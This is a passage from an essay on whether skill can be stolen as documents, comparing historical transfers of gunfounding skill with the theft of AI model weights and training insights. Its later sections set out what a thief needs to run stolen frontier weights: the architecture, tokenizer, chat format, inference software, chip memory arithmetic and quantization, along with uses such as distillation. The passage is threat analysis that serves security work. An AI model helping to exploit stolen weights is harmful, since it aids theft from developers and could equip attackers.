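Russia was less successful at improving the foundry. In 1855 the works was still using fourteen boring machines that Gascoigne had installed in 1796, and Pashkov estimates that it had no more mechanical power in the late 1850s than at the end of the eighteenth century. During the Crimean War the works failed to complete its military orders and had to look for pig iron at other works. Soviet historians blamed serfdom and the backwardness of the economy. A shortage of people able to redesign the machinery might also have contributed, but a government had little reason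 to pay for new machines in peacetime while the old ones still worked.

### Trainees from Tula and a teenager from Carron

In the 1780s Russia also sent two gunsmiths from Tula, Alexei Surnin and Yakov Leontiev, to train in England. Gunsmiths made small arms, so neither man was likely to bring back much that would help a cannon founder. It is also unclear what Surnin changed at Tula when he returned, so his training is weak evidence for or against sending apprentices abroad.

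Prussia, like Russia, looked for its expert in Britain. In 1789 Count Friedrich Wilhelm von Reden toured Britain for the Prussian government with Johann Friedrich Wedding, an inspector of industrial buildings, to learn how to design and run large coke furnaces. They took notes on the equipment and practices at several foundries, and Bailey writes that they came to see certain skilled tradesmen as the key to the industry.

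John Smeaton recommended John Baildon, who was sixteen. Baildon's father was an engineer and metallurgist at Carron, and the boy had often gone there with him to learn how to run a coke furnace. He had also studied mechanics, hydraulics and technical drawing with a teacher in Stirling. In July 1792 a cousin of Count Reden told Baildon that Reden was ready to offer a contract, and advised him to collect any drawings and plans that might be useful. Baildon left the next year with a letter of recommendation from Crawford of Carron, so at least one person at the company seems to have been willing to help him leave.

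By March 1794 Baildon was designing furnaces for a new royal foundry at Gliwice in Upper Silesia. He finished a coke furnace there that made two and a half tons of pig iron a day, then helped to design a larger works at Chorzów, which began production in 1802. Hayange and Le Creusot had already made iron with coke, although Bailey calls the Gliwice furnace the first on the Continent to use it. Bailey also credits Baildon with putting Silesian ironmaking twenty years ahead of its neighbours', but gives no output figures.

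Baildon's case suggests that a state did not always need to import a whole workforce. One young man with drawings and a practical education got a coke furnace working, in a region that already had coal and an iron foundry dating from 1754. But Bailey gives no figures for any cannon made at Gliwice, and making pig iron was only the first part of a gunfounder's job.

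## Were skilled workers always necessary, and were they ever sufficient?

France and Russia both hired founders as well as collecting drawings, so neither case shows what drawings could do alone. Nobody knows how the Russians at Petrozavodsk would have fared with Carron's plans but without the Scots. In 1850, one local government in Japan had to try casting iron guns from a Dutch book, without any Dutch founders.

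### Saga builds a foundry from a book

Saga, a domain in south-west Japan under its own lord, shared the duty of guarding Nagasaki, where the Dutch had a trading post. In about 1850 it decided to build new batteries on islands outside the harbour, but it could not get enough bronze guns to fill them. Japanese founders could not melt enough iron at once for a large gun, according to a handout by Saga City's Board of Education (2010) for visitors to its excavation of the foundry. They needed an air furnace, which nobody in Japan had yet used to cast guns.

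The book was Ulrich Huguenin's account of casting methods at the royal iron-gun foundry in Liège, which was published in 1826, so nobody had to steal it. Sugitani Yōsuke, who had studied Dutch in Nagasaki and Edo (now Tokyo), helped to translate it and became the project's technical chief. In his own summary of the work, he wrote that Saga took its casting method entirely from Huguenin. Before starting, the domain also sent an official to question Japanese experts on western gunnery, but they too were learning from books.

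Work on the first furnace began in July 1850 and took four months. (Saga's records use the lunar calendar, so these months fell some weeks later than the western ones.) Sugitani described sixteen firings, and these are the main ones:

| Firing | Date | Iron loaded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 1850 | 900 kg | About 30 kg ran out; no gun |
| 2 | February 1851 | 1,200 kg | Half the iron stayed in the furnace; no gun |
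| 3 and 4 | February 1851 | not given | No gun |
| 5 | April 1851 | 900 kg | First gun, cast around a core |
| 7 | May 1851 | 1,800 kg | All the iron melted; gun burst in testing |
| 8 | July 1851 | 1,800 kg | First solid-cast gun; burst with a small charge |
| 12 | January 1852 | 1,800 kg | Iron ran much better; gun burst with a heavy charge |
| 14 | May 1852 | 1,800 kg | Iron ran well; no visible cavities in the gun |
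| 15 | June 1852 | 7,200 kg in four furnaces | First 36-pounder |

Four firings therefore failed before Saga cast its first gun, nine months after starting the furnace. The founders took longer to make guns they trusted. Sugitani thought the gun from the fourteenth firing was nearly as good as a western one. When the domain's lord came to watch the fifteenth, the official in charge wrote that everyone felt relieved for the first time. By September 1852, a little over two years after the project began, Saga had four finished 36-pounders.

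The burst guns make the early record look worse than it was. The handout's summary of Sugitani's notes lists all eleven guns he counted as having burst in tests, but it then describes six as untested. The entries for each firing also show six untested. The founders had tested only five, and they were trying to find out how much the guns could take. The gun from the twelfth firing burst with 4.13 kilograms of powder behind a ball of 4.05 kilograms, a far heavier charge than a crew would have used in battle. When the founders examined the broken metal, they found it slightly more even in most of the guns than in the one tested before, but clearly less even in the gun from the eighth firing.

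### What the book left out

Huguenin's book helped most when something went wrong. After the second failure, Sugitani found a passage explaining that iron changes and becomes as thick as syrup if the furnace is not hot enough, which was what he had seen. A good book could describe the symptoms of a mistake as well as the dimensions of a furnace, and a reader who had just made the mistake would recognise them. But Sugitani still needed four more firings to stop the iron thickening. He also found that lumps of iron with rusty surfaces melted last, and that stirring them into the liquid metal helped, although the first time he tried this, the stirring took so long that the gun came out worse than the earlier ones.

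Local craftsmen supplied other answers. The project employed metal founders and swordsmiths alongside the scholars of Dutch, and Saga Museum's *Picture of the Tsuiji reverberatory furnace* notes that the domain recruited them regardless of social rank. The founders used a core for the first three guns, as Japanese founders already did for bronze cannon. Men in the domain also had some recent practice. According to Takeo City's *Cannon Casting in Takeo*, a branch of the ruling family had been running a cannon foundry there since at least 1836.

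Saga also produced porcelain. The founders made their furnace bricks with clay from hills where potters dug the clay for their kiln stands. For the moulds, they first tried a sticky earth from Amakusa, which was no good, and then a gritty sand that potters used, which worked well. Potters would have been used to tests like squeezing a handful of moulding sand. Archaeologists have also found the small discs on which potters fired porcelain in the furnace waste, though they don't know what the gunfounders did with them.

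Boring was slower to improve. Saga Museum's *Model of boring machine of cannons* says that the founders built the machine from drawings in Dutch documents but drove it with a waterwheel instead of steam. The wheel was not ready for the first solid gun, so men turned the drill by hand. The bore was crooked, and Sugitani suspected that this had helped the gun to burst. Even with the wheel, the first cut went in only about 30 centimetres in a day and a night. The wheel kept breaking down, and then the river fell and stopped the work for months, a delay that even a perfect understanding of the drawings would not have prevented.

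### How good were the guns?

In 1853, after American and Russian warships had arrived, Japan's central government, the shogunate, asked Saga for 200 iron guns. Saga was still not confident that it could cast them reliably and agreed to make 50. It built new furnaces for them at Tafuse, close to the first site. A visitor from another domain reported in 1855 that the furnaces kept leaning over and that Saga had rebuilt them 21 times.

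Saga also stopped relying on books alone. In 1854 Sugitani and his colleagues got permission to visit the Dutch at Nagasaki, and brought samples of raw iron and broken castings to ask whether the iron was suitable. The next year they questioned a Dutch ship's captain. The founders got no furnace training from these conversations, but they could now ask about their own iron, which Huguenin had never seen.

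In April 1857 Saga learnt that two of its 36-pounders had burst in the batteries guarding Edo. It blamed the composition of the iron, which came from Iwami province. As a precaution, it reduced the powder charges of its guns at Nagasaki. When Dutch visitors later asked why those guns were so thick, Saga's officials replied that their casting was not yet good enough for thinner ones.

The men who cast the iron had a motive to blame it, but a study of another Japanese foundry makes their explanation more believable. *Nirayama Reverberatory furnace and its Cannon Casting* (2006) reports melting experiments on the furnace at Nirayama. It concludes that the works made at least three iron guns, but that casting went poorly because the founders could not get pig iron with enough silicon, which helps cast iron set grey instead of white. If Iwami iron was also low in silicon, more skilled founders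 might have known to reject it, but they would still have had to find different iron.

Nirayama also shows how much skilled people mattered once Japan had some. According to Saga City, every Japanese air furnace of the period followed Huguenin's book. Yet in 1853 the official planning the Nirayama furnace asked Saga to send him somebody who knew how to build one and cast with it. According to Saga City's page on Sugitani, he went there in 1857 to give technical advice.

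The domain of Chōshū made a similar request in 1855. According to MLIT, Japan's ministry for land, transport and tourism, Chōshū sent four men to Saga to learn about the furnace, but Saga refused to share its secrets, and one of the four went home with rough sketches. Chōshū's furnace still stands at Hagi, but it does not seem to have made any iron guns. Saga had worked from a whole book and spent two years on trials, while Chōshū had a few sketches, so the comparison is as much evidence about the quality of the documents as about the need for teachers.

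Huguenin's book worked for smelting as well. IDE-JETRO's *Iron and Steel*, a history from a Japanese research institute, describes how Ōshima Takatō used the book as a manual for a small blast furnace at Kamaishi, and attributes his success to applying European principles to local conditions. The furnace first made iron in December 1857 but ran steadily only from March 1859, after Ōshima changed the bellows and how his men prepared the ore.

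The Japanese founders therefore did without foreign workmen, but they had two large advantages: they were already skilled in related trades, and Saga's government was willing to pay for two years of failures. They also skipped the hardest part of the British process by buying their pig iron ready-made. The guns they learnt to make were out of date, since Huguenin had described the methods of the 1820s. Saga later bought breech-loading Armstrong guns from Britain, and Saga City thinks that enthusiasm for the furnaces faded quickly once the shogunate allowed domains to buy weapons abroad.

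### An expert at La Cavada

Even expert founders could fail. The Spanish works at La Cavada tried solid casting in the 1760s and 1770s under Jean Maritz, who was as well qualified as anyone in Europe. He had replaced hollow casting with boring machines at Strasbourg in the 1740s, and in 1755 he became inspector-general of the French gun foundries. But the iron guns that La Cavada cast by his method reportedly did badly.

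British tests from 1774 found solid-cast iron guns better than hollow-cast ones, according to *British Gunfounding after the Weald*, so the method itself was not the problem. The problem may have been that Maritz's skill did not suit Spanish iron. His foundry at Strasbourg cast bronze, whose quality a founder could control by weighing out copper and tin, while iron was much less predictable. Spain could offer little help with the change from bronze to iron, since the crown had long preferred bronze for its ships and fortresses (Aguilar Escobar 2023).

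This explanation needs better evidence than a report that guns failed. The Verbruggens examined Carron's broken guns, so they could say that the metal was bad. Without a similar examination of La Cavada's guns, their failures could equally have come from hurried work, poor furnaces or lack of money, which was a problem for Spanish gunfounding throughout the period. The evidence from elsewhere is stronger. William Wilkinson would not commit himself at Le Creusot until he had tested the local coal, and Gascoigne's men had to give up coke and relearn their trade with charcoal and lake ore. Both cases suggest that experts knew a good way to find the right mixture but still had to work it out for the local materials.

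### Enfield buys its skill in machines

In the 1850s Britain was trying to catch up with the United States in gun making. Craftsmen assembled British army muskets by hand, filing each part until it fitted. Machine tools at the American arsenal in Springfield allowed it "to dispense with mere manual dexterity", according to a memoir reproduced by Bibliomania. The parts were also interchangeable, so a mainspring made for one rifle would work in any other from the same machines, according to Hagley's *A Green Machine from the Green Mountain State*.

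The British government decided to buy the system. It ordered machines for the Royal Small Arms Factory at Enfield, north of London, from Robbins & Lawrence, a firm in Windsor, Vermont, whose rifles had won a medal at London's Great Exhibition of 1851. American Rifleman's *The Robbins & Lawrence Story* puts the order at 150 machine tools, while Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, lists 116 (61 milling machines, 17 drilling machines and 38 others). Another American company, Ames, supplied machines for making the wooden stocks.

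The gunstock machines are the clearest example of skill built into a machine. Science Museum's *Gunstock Copy turning lathe, 1857* describes a lathe whose cutter followed a metal model of the finished stock, so every stock came out the same shape. Another machine cut the hollow for the lock, the rifle's firing mechanism. According to Science Museum Group's *Lock recessing machine for making wooden gunstocks, 1857*, it used five differently shaped cutters in turn, guided by a metal template. Doing this by hand took years of practice, while the machine's operator mainly had to load it correctly and keep the cutters sharp.

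Britain hired at least one American as well. James Burton had been acting master armorer at Harpers Ferry, a US government armoury in Virginia. Civil War News' *The Windsor Enfield* reports that in 1855 he signed a five-year agreement to oversee the installation of the machines and the manufacture of the rifles. He is the only American named at Enfield in these accounts, which don't give the number of others who came. Some probably did, since one man could hardly have set up more than a hundred machines, but Burton's contract suggests the British thought they needed somebody who understood the whole system more than they needed people who could file a lock.

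The American machinery was running by March 1856, about two years after the order. Enfield got a factory in roughly the time Saga took to make its first satisfactory guns.

Robbins & Lawrence did much worse with the same rifle. The firm had also agreed to make 25,000 Enfields itself, with the promise of an order for 300,000 more, though Lawrence was wary of the enormous cost of tooling up. In September 1856 the firm defaulted with 14,600 rifles still undelivered, and it failed when the British government foreclosed. Its people had built the machines and had both the skill and the designs, but the firm lacked money and time.

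Machines could do this for rifles because so much of the work was cutting solid material to shape, and a template can guide a cutting tool. The quality of a cast-iron gun depended on how tons of metal melted, flowed and cooled, which no template could guide, and even the best boring mill could not make a bad casting good afterwards.

### East Germany measures its spying

Most of the evidence so far comes from single foundries, where one bad batch of ore or one good manager can decide the result. A Cold War case allows a statistical test of what stolen information is worth. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in West German companies and universities. The informants were mostly engineers and other salaried employees who stayed in their jobs and passed on documents and samples, so East Germany got the information without gaining the workers.

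The conventional view was that industrial espionage achieved little. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) summarises the argument that technologically lagging economies have trouble absorbing what they steal, and that Soviet acquisitions often led to dead ends.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They find that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Total factor productivity is the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, which depends on knowledge, among other things.

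Glitz and Meyersson describe their method in a 2017 working paper of the same title. They used the Stasi's database, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall and lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information received between 1968 and 1989. Stasi evaluators had tagged each piece with keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson used to assign the pieces to sixteen industries. They then tested whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more over the next three years in industries that had just received more information relative to their output. They controlled for each industry's starting gap, its patenting, its usual rate of change, and events that affected every industry at once. In the working paper, one standard deviation more information narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points.

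The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson tried to account for this in two ways. First, they looked only at informants who were already active in 1970, because a spy placed in a chemical company before then would mostly have kept sending chemical secrets, whatever the Stasi wanted later. Second, they looked at what happened when a productive informant suddenly stopped reporting, often because he had retired or lost his job. Both methods gave larger effects than the simple comparison. The second could be biased if West German counter-intelligence caught more spies in industries that were advancing quickly, though Glitz and Meyersson found no sign of this.

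They also found that the flow of secrets to East Germany did not, overall, predict how West German productivity changed relative to eighteen other countries, which had received none of the secrets. I am more cautious about the exact size of the effect than about its direction, since sixteen industries is a small sample.

For comparison with the gunfounders, the most useful result is that the benefit of stolen secrets depended on how far East Germany already lagged. Glitz and Meyersson split the data into four groups by East Germany's initial productivity gap with West Germany. The estimated effect was six times as large in the group with the smallest gap as in the group with the third-smallest, and indistinguishable from zero in the group with the largest. East German engineers could apparently use a stolen document when they were already doing nearly the same work. The country had plenty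 of such engineers. Hünermund and Hipp (2024) note in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* that East Germany employed a larger share of its workforce in research than West Germany did.

East German state companies could also ask for what they were missing, which a gunfounder working from a smuggled plan could rarely do. They sent the Stasi lists of what they needed, and the optical firm Carl Zeiss Jena had a Stasi branch office on site. In November 1986 the firm's director requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and during 1988 several sources delivered technology for it.

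Only a small part of the stolen material seems to have mattered. Most of the measured gain came from items that Stasi evaluators rated "very valuable", which made up less than 3 per cent of the items they rated. Items with low ratings also appeared to help somewhat, but the large groups with middling ratings did not. Either the evaluators were poor judges, or the estimates for small groups are unreliable.

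### The cost to East German research

Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Glitz and Meyersson found that industries receiving more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, while West German patenting did not change. They therefore allowed for extra East German research when they estimated what would have happened without the spying.

Patents are a rough measure of research in any country, and a rougher one in East Germany. Hünermund and Hipp explain that employees of state organisations had to take out "economic patents", which let the state and all its companies use the invention. In return, the inventor received a one-off payment of up to two months' salary. This system could have encouraged many applications of little use, so a fall in patents may exaggerate the fall in useful research.

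In electronics, by far the Stasi's main target, espionage slowed East Germany's decline relative to West Germany but did not stop it. West German productivity in the industry rose from about 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, and the 2017 version estimates that it would have been about 6.6 times without espionage. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson describing espionage as "a way to keep up", not a way to become a world leader.

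The stolen information may still have made East German researchers more capable. Hünermund and Hipp followed 25,218 inventors who were active in 1989 and 1990, shortly before most of their employers closed or were reorganised. Inventors in fields that had received more secrets were more likely to move to new employers and continue patenting in reunified Germany. If the spying caused this, some researchers had gained skill from the stolen documents, much as Sugitani did from Huguenin's book. The East German figures come mostly from information that arrived without the people who produced it, whereas Caprettini's estimate for eighteenth-century France covers both bribed workmen and stolen papers.

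### A rule that fits these cases

Designs can be enough for people who already do similar work, have suitable materials, and can keep failing until they work out what the author left out. Trudaine de Montigny was therefore too pessimistic when he said that crafts would never pass between nations in writing. People without related skills need somebody who has done the job before. A state needs fewer such people when a machine, rather than a worker, controls the part of the job that determines quality.

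Experienced workers mainly saved time and reduced the number of spoiled castings. Saga took about two years to cast a few guns it trusted and was still making them thick for safety six years later. Gascoigne's men, by contrast, were making ten large guns a week within about three years of arriving. But skill was never sufficient without the right metal, power and money, as Wilkinson found at Indret and Robbins & Lawrence found in Vermont.

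Copiers also had to keep copying as gun making advanced. Saga could learn from Huguenin's book only what cannon founders knew in 1826, and no amount of practice with it would have produced an Armstrong gun.

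## What can a thief do with stolen weights that a thief of gun drawings could not do?

Saga's gun founders had a whole book to follow and still needed two years of trials. A thief who copies an AI model's weights skips the equivalent of those trials because the developer has already trained the model. The weights are closer to a finished gun than to a drawing, and the thief can make a thousand copies for the price of the storage.

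### Guns, drawings and founders

Like a finished gun, weights are ready to use but reveal little about how they were made. The hundred guns meant for the *Pearl* would still have needed carriages, powder and crews, just as a thief with weights needs chips, software and engineers. But to get one more gun, Spain would have had to smuggle again or build a foundry. A thief can copy weights perfectly without anything like a foundry, although running several copies at the same time takes more chips. The thief can also retrain the model for a new purpose. The developer still has the original, so nothing goes missing to reveal the theft.

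Algorithmic insights are the closest thing in AI to gun designs. They are the techniques and know-how that help developers build, train or run better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, sorts them by the stage at which they help: designing and training a model, improving it after the main training, or running it.

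A founder who had a gun design still had to make the gun himself. A computer carries out training code exactly, so stolen code also resembles a boring mill, which did part of the work itself. Some AI insights also take much less information to convey than a gun design. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

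AI researchers, like cannon founders, know things that nobody has written down. But a founder's judgement was largely in his hands and eyes, whereas researchers do most of their work in code, documents and messages. A thief who stole many of those files could probably learn more of what a researcher knows than a reader of Monge's manual could learn of what a founder knew.

| In AI | Nearest counterpart in gun making | Where the match fails |
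|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Finished gun | Thieves can copy the file freely and retrain the model |
| Algorithmic insights | Designs | Some fit into a single conversation |
| Training code | Designs, or a boring mill | A computer follows the code exactly |
| Researchers | Founders | Much of their work is already in files |
| Chips, electricity and data | Ore, fuel and water power | Chips of one type behave alike everywhere, while ore varied by district |

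### Using a model or building the next one

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a leading model's weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", because the thief can run and adapt the model without doing any more research. Insights make it possible to build further models, and a good training method can improve successive generations, so they consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model.

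One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. A thief who had learnt the method before its inventors published it would have had no model to use, but if they could train models themselves, they could have made every later one more useful.

Many thieves lack the computing power, data and engineering talent to use a stolen training recipe, though they could sell it to someone who has them. Similarly, the documents the Stasi stole had no measurable benefit for the East German industries that were furthest behind.

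Good methods can greatly reduce the computing power and money needed to train a model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of one model, but this left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Even with excellent methods, DeepSeek needed a great many chips, and a thief would need them too.

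RAND supports its distinction with reasoning rather than measurements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to estimate the damage from any particular theft, and they asked their twenty experts mainly about who could steal insights and how to stop the thieves. I find the argument convincing mainly because the gun trade provides independent examples of buyers, such as Spain, who could use a weapon but not make one.

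### What it takes to run the file

An earlier RAND report on protecting model weights (2024) named only two things a thief would need besides the weights: computing power and the model's architecture. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words a language model processes), or about 750 words. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

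In an interview, Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, gave a slightly longer list of what a thief would need, adding some understanding of machine learning (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). He called all these extras "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. The comparison with training is fair, but it is less useful for judging how much work the extras involve, which is easier to judge from a model that outsiders have tried to run.

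Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Its developer is Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. To run it, somebody has to supply the following:

- The architecture sets out which numbers to multiply by which, and in what order. The weights are useless as a mere list.
- The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. With the wrong tokenizer, even a perfect copy of the weights would receive nonsense.
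- The chat format marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer should begin.
- The inference software spreads the weights over many chips, does the calculations, and stores intermediate results so that the chips need not repeat them.
- Engineers have to make all this work on the chips they have.

The inference software took the most work for K3. vLLM (2026), a preview by the makers of the widely used open-source program of that name, explains why. Most models store a separate entry for every token they process, but many of K3's layers instead update a single large record. vLLM's engineers had to redesign part of their storage system so that two requests with the same opening text could share the computation for that text. They also needed new low-level programs to make the calculations fast on NVIDIA and AMD chips.

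The chat format seems minor in comparison, but it caused serious trouble with an earlier model, Kimi K2. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of K2's tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something. Moonshot's own service made almost 1,300 calls, all correctly formed, while the engineer's copy made only 218 valid ones. The weights were fine, but vLLM was dropping a setting that added the marker for the start of the model's answer, so the model often continued the conversation instead of replying. Two smaller formatting faults caused further failures. After repairs, the copy made about a thousand valid calls.

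Moonshot's engineers helped to find the causes and corrected their own files, which they would be unlikely to do for a thief. The copy still made over 300 faulty calls after that, partly because the weights did not include a program that Moonshot's service used to stop the model from calling tools it had not been offered.

### If the architecture is missing

Computer Architecture Today, a blog on computer hardware, takes the strictest view, that stolen weights are useless unless the thief also recovers the model's architecture. Few people would dispute this, but opinions differ on how hard the architecture is to recover.

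Contributors to an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, gave very different answers. One pointed out that a weights file at least lists the model's tensors (the blocks of numbers it is made of), with their sizes and probably useful names. A thief could then try the common activation functions (simple formulas applied between the model's layers) and keep whichever worked best. But the contributor doubted that anyone could find a whole architecture by trying every combination.

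Another guessed that the work could take anything from "many person-months" to "millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the developer had used. Getting Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, to work properly had taken a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code. These are informal guesses, and their range is too wide to help in planning a defence.

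Parts of K3 contain 896 small networks, called experts, of which the model uses 16 for each token, plus some shared ones. A thief could probably count the experts from the file. The number 16 is a setting, not a trained weight, so the thief would have to find it elsewhere or by trial, which would be easy enough. It would be much harder to work out an unfamiliar calculation, such as K3's method of letting later layers read from earlier ones, from the sizes of the tensors alone.

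A thief is unlikely to end up with the weights but not the architecture. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and more people need to know it. Contributors to the discussion also expected anyone who could steal the weights to get at least part of the code. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, writes that the thief would probably have taken many other secrets too. I therefore would not count on a secret architecture to make stolen weights useless, except perhaps against a thief who had only one brief chance to copy files.

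### How fast outsiders get a new model running

Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of its training software (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The vLLM team had suggested the delay between announcement and release so that its engineers could prepare. They had Moonshot's help and some of its code, and chosen partners were testing the software before the release.

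Within days, it seems, an outside user had K3 running on sixteen of NVIDIA's H200 chips. The user's report is on Moonshot AI's page for the model at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. vLLM's version failed at first because it put about 130 gigabytes of weights on each chip instead of the expected 98, which left too little memory for anything else. A competing program, SGLang, worked after the user corrected a network setting and moved some temporary files. It took thirteen minutes to start.

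An engineer with stolen weights who gets a setting wrong can change it and try again the same day, because each experiment takes only thirteen minutes to give a result. Saga's founders averaged more than a month between firings. This may be the most important practical difference between the two kinds of theft, because people use trial and error to make up for what a document leaves out.

K3's users, however, had official instructions that a thief would lack. Developers of open-weight models generally want outsiders to succeed. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it warned in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* that engineers would have to adapt software written for other open models, and it published a basic working version to help them. K3 and gpt-oss show how fast skilled outsiders can work with the developer's support. A thief with only the weights would be slower, but one who had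 also taken the developer's own inference software might be nearly as fast, since that software already runs the model.

Getting answers from a model is also easier than getting its best answers. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the “Chain of Trust”* describes widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other companies' copies of its models. Many complaints came from users who chose the wrong settings for how the model picks its next word. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that open models tend to come as opaque weights with loose instructions for a single type of system.

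A thief could detect some of these faults by comparing the stolen model with the developer's public service, as the engineer testing K2 did. That would not work for a model the developer had never released. But a flawed copy might still be good enough for somebody who wanted help with a cyberattack.

### Will it fit on eight chips?

A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. The weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1,050 GB. An H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. The model fits with 78 GB to spare, or slightly less than 10 GB per chip.

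That is hardly enough, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing and for the software itself. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a set of instructions for running the model, explains that the program normally uses only 90 per cent of a chip's memory. On eight chips that would be 1,015 GB, less than the weights alone take up. At 95 per cent, the highest setting the instructions suggest, the program would have 1,072 GB, of which only 22 GB could be used for text across the whole server.

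The thief could buy more chips, or store the numbers less precisely (quantization), which can make the model's answers somewhat worse.

| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | Memory left on eight H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 2,100 GB | None (972 GB too little) |
| One byte | 1,050 GB | 78 GB |
| Half a byte | 525 GB | 603 GB |

Moonshot AI's deployment advice matches this arithmetic. K2 has about a trillion parameters, and the *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives sixteen H200s as the minimum for running it at one byte per parameter with long texts. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives a minimum of eight for a version stored at half a byte per parameter. Real files are somewhat larger than the simple calculation suggests. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, lists a half-byte version of a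 later Kimi model at 594 GB and says it needs about 640 GB of chip memory.

Outsiders cannot calculate how many chips the leading closed models need, because developers do not publish the models' sizes. RAND could give only an outside estimate for GPT-4, which put its weights in the terabytes (thousands of gigabytes). A state planning to steal a model might therefore not know how many chips it needed until it had the file.

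### One team or millions of customers

The user who ran K3 on sixteen chips got 16.8 tokens a second, or nearly thirteen words, from a single request. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens a second. At that rate, the chips would produce 12.7 million tokens a day, or roughly 9.5 million words, including the reasoning that K3 writes before it answers. This would be plenty for a small team of hackers or weapons researchers.

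Serving the public takes much more hardware. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, calls for 32 H200s, and LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system that uses 128 H200s for the smaller K2. Such models use only a few of their experts for each token, so the chips work efficiently only when they handle many requests together. A private user with a few requests therefore pays more per token, and RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens is probably for a busy service.

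Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for an unusually good model that its developer had not yet released, but expects the developer to respond by releasing it. The supply of chips therefore limits a thief much as the supply of guns limited Spain at sea.

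### What the weights do not teach

A thief who can run a model may not know how to train a better one. A finished gun no longer had its casting head, and weights likewise contain no record of which data the developer threw out, which experiments failed, or how the engineers rescued a failing training run. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out this kind of earlier work.

Banerjee thinks a thief would learn the architecture from stolen weights "but not much else", while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. A reader of Banerjee's essay suggests that a thief might also work out some of the training data. All of them could be right, since a finished model reveals more about its structure than about how its developer trained it.

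A thief could also use a stolen model to train a new one, which was never possible with a gun. In this method, called distillation, the new model learns from the old one's answers and can pick up some of its abilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count distillation among the reasons for DeepSeek's success. But the thief would not learn from distillation alone how to go beyond the stolen model. Périer had the same problem with his copies of Watt's steam engine, which were always one improvement behind, and the thief's advantage would shrink as other developers improved their models.

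### A model that can do engineering

A stolen model might help the thief develop other models by explaining an error message, writing missing code or suggesting the next experiment. If so, the thief would get some of the developer's skill along with the weights, and RAND's distinction between weights and insights would become less sharp. A stolen cannon could not answer questions about gunfounding, and Huguenin's book could answer only those it already covered.

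People already use AI for this kind of work. The user who ran K3 in July 2026 posted the two scripts that started it and labelled them "generated", presumably meaning that an AI model had written them. The scripts contain the fixes for the network setting and the temporary files. Finding such fixes is a small example of the skill needed to run an unfamiliar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also in 2026, discuss coding assistants with broad access to AI companies' code and systems that automate research as possible leaks, but do not measure how well these tools work.

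A thief could start with help from an open-weight model such as K3 and switch to the stolen model once it was running. The stolen model would be most valuable if it were better at AI research than any model the thief could download. Banerjee imagines, as an illustration, a future model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. A country that stole it before release could speed up its own research about as much and might overtake its rivals. A country with fewer chips would probably gain less, because researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run the model.

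Banerjee suggests that a thief might even extract a developer's secret techniques by asking the stolen model for them, if the developer had trained it on internal documents. One of his readers doubts that today's models were trained on such material. But RAND recommends controlling the use of secret techniques as training data, so its researchers evidently consider the risk real.

A stolen model can supply only part of what the thief lacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that exploiting an insight takes computing power, data and talent, and a model that can do AI engineering mainly replaces talent. William Wilkinson's skill did not give Indret good iron. Similarly, a thief whose stolen model wrote excellent training code would still need thousands of chips to run that code.

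## How long would stolen weights keep their value?

Gunfounding skill spread slowly but stayed useful for a long time. The Alexandrovsky works needed about three years under Gascoigne to make good guns in quantity, then kept his boring machines for decades. England's lead in cast-iron guns lasted most of a century. A thief can copy weights over a network and might have the model running within weeks, but a few months later anyone may be able to download an equally good one.

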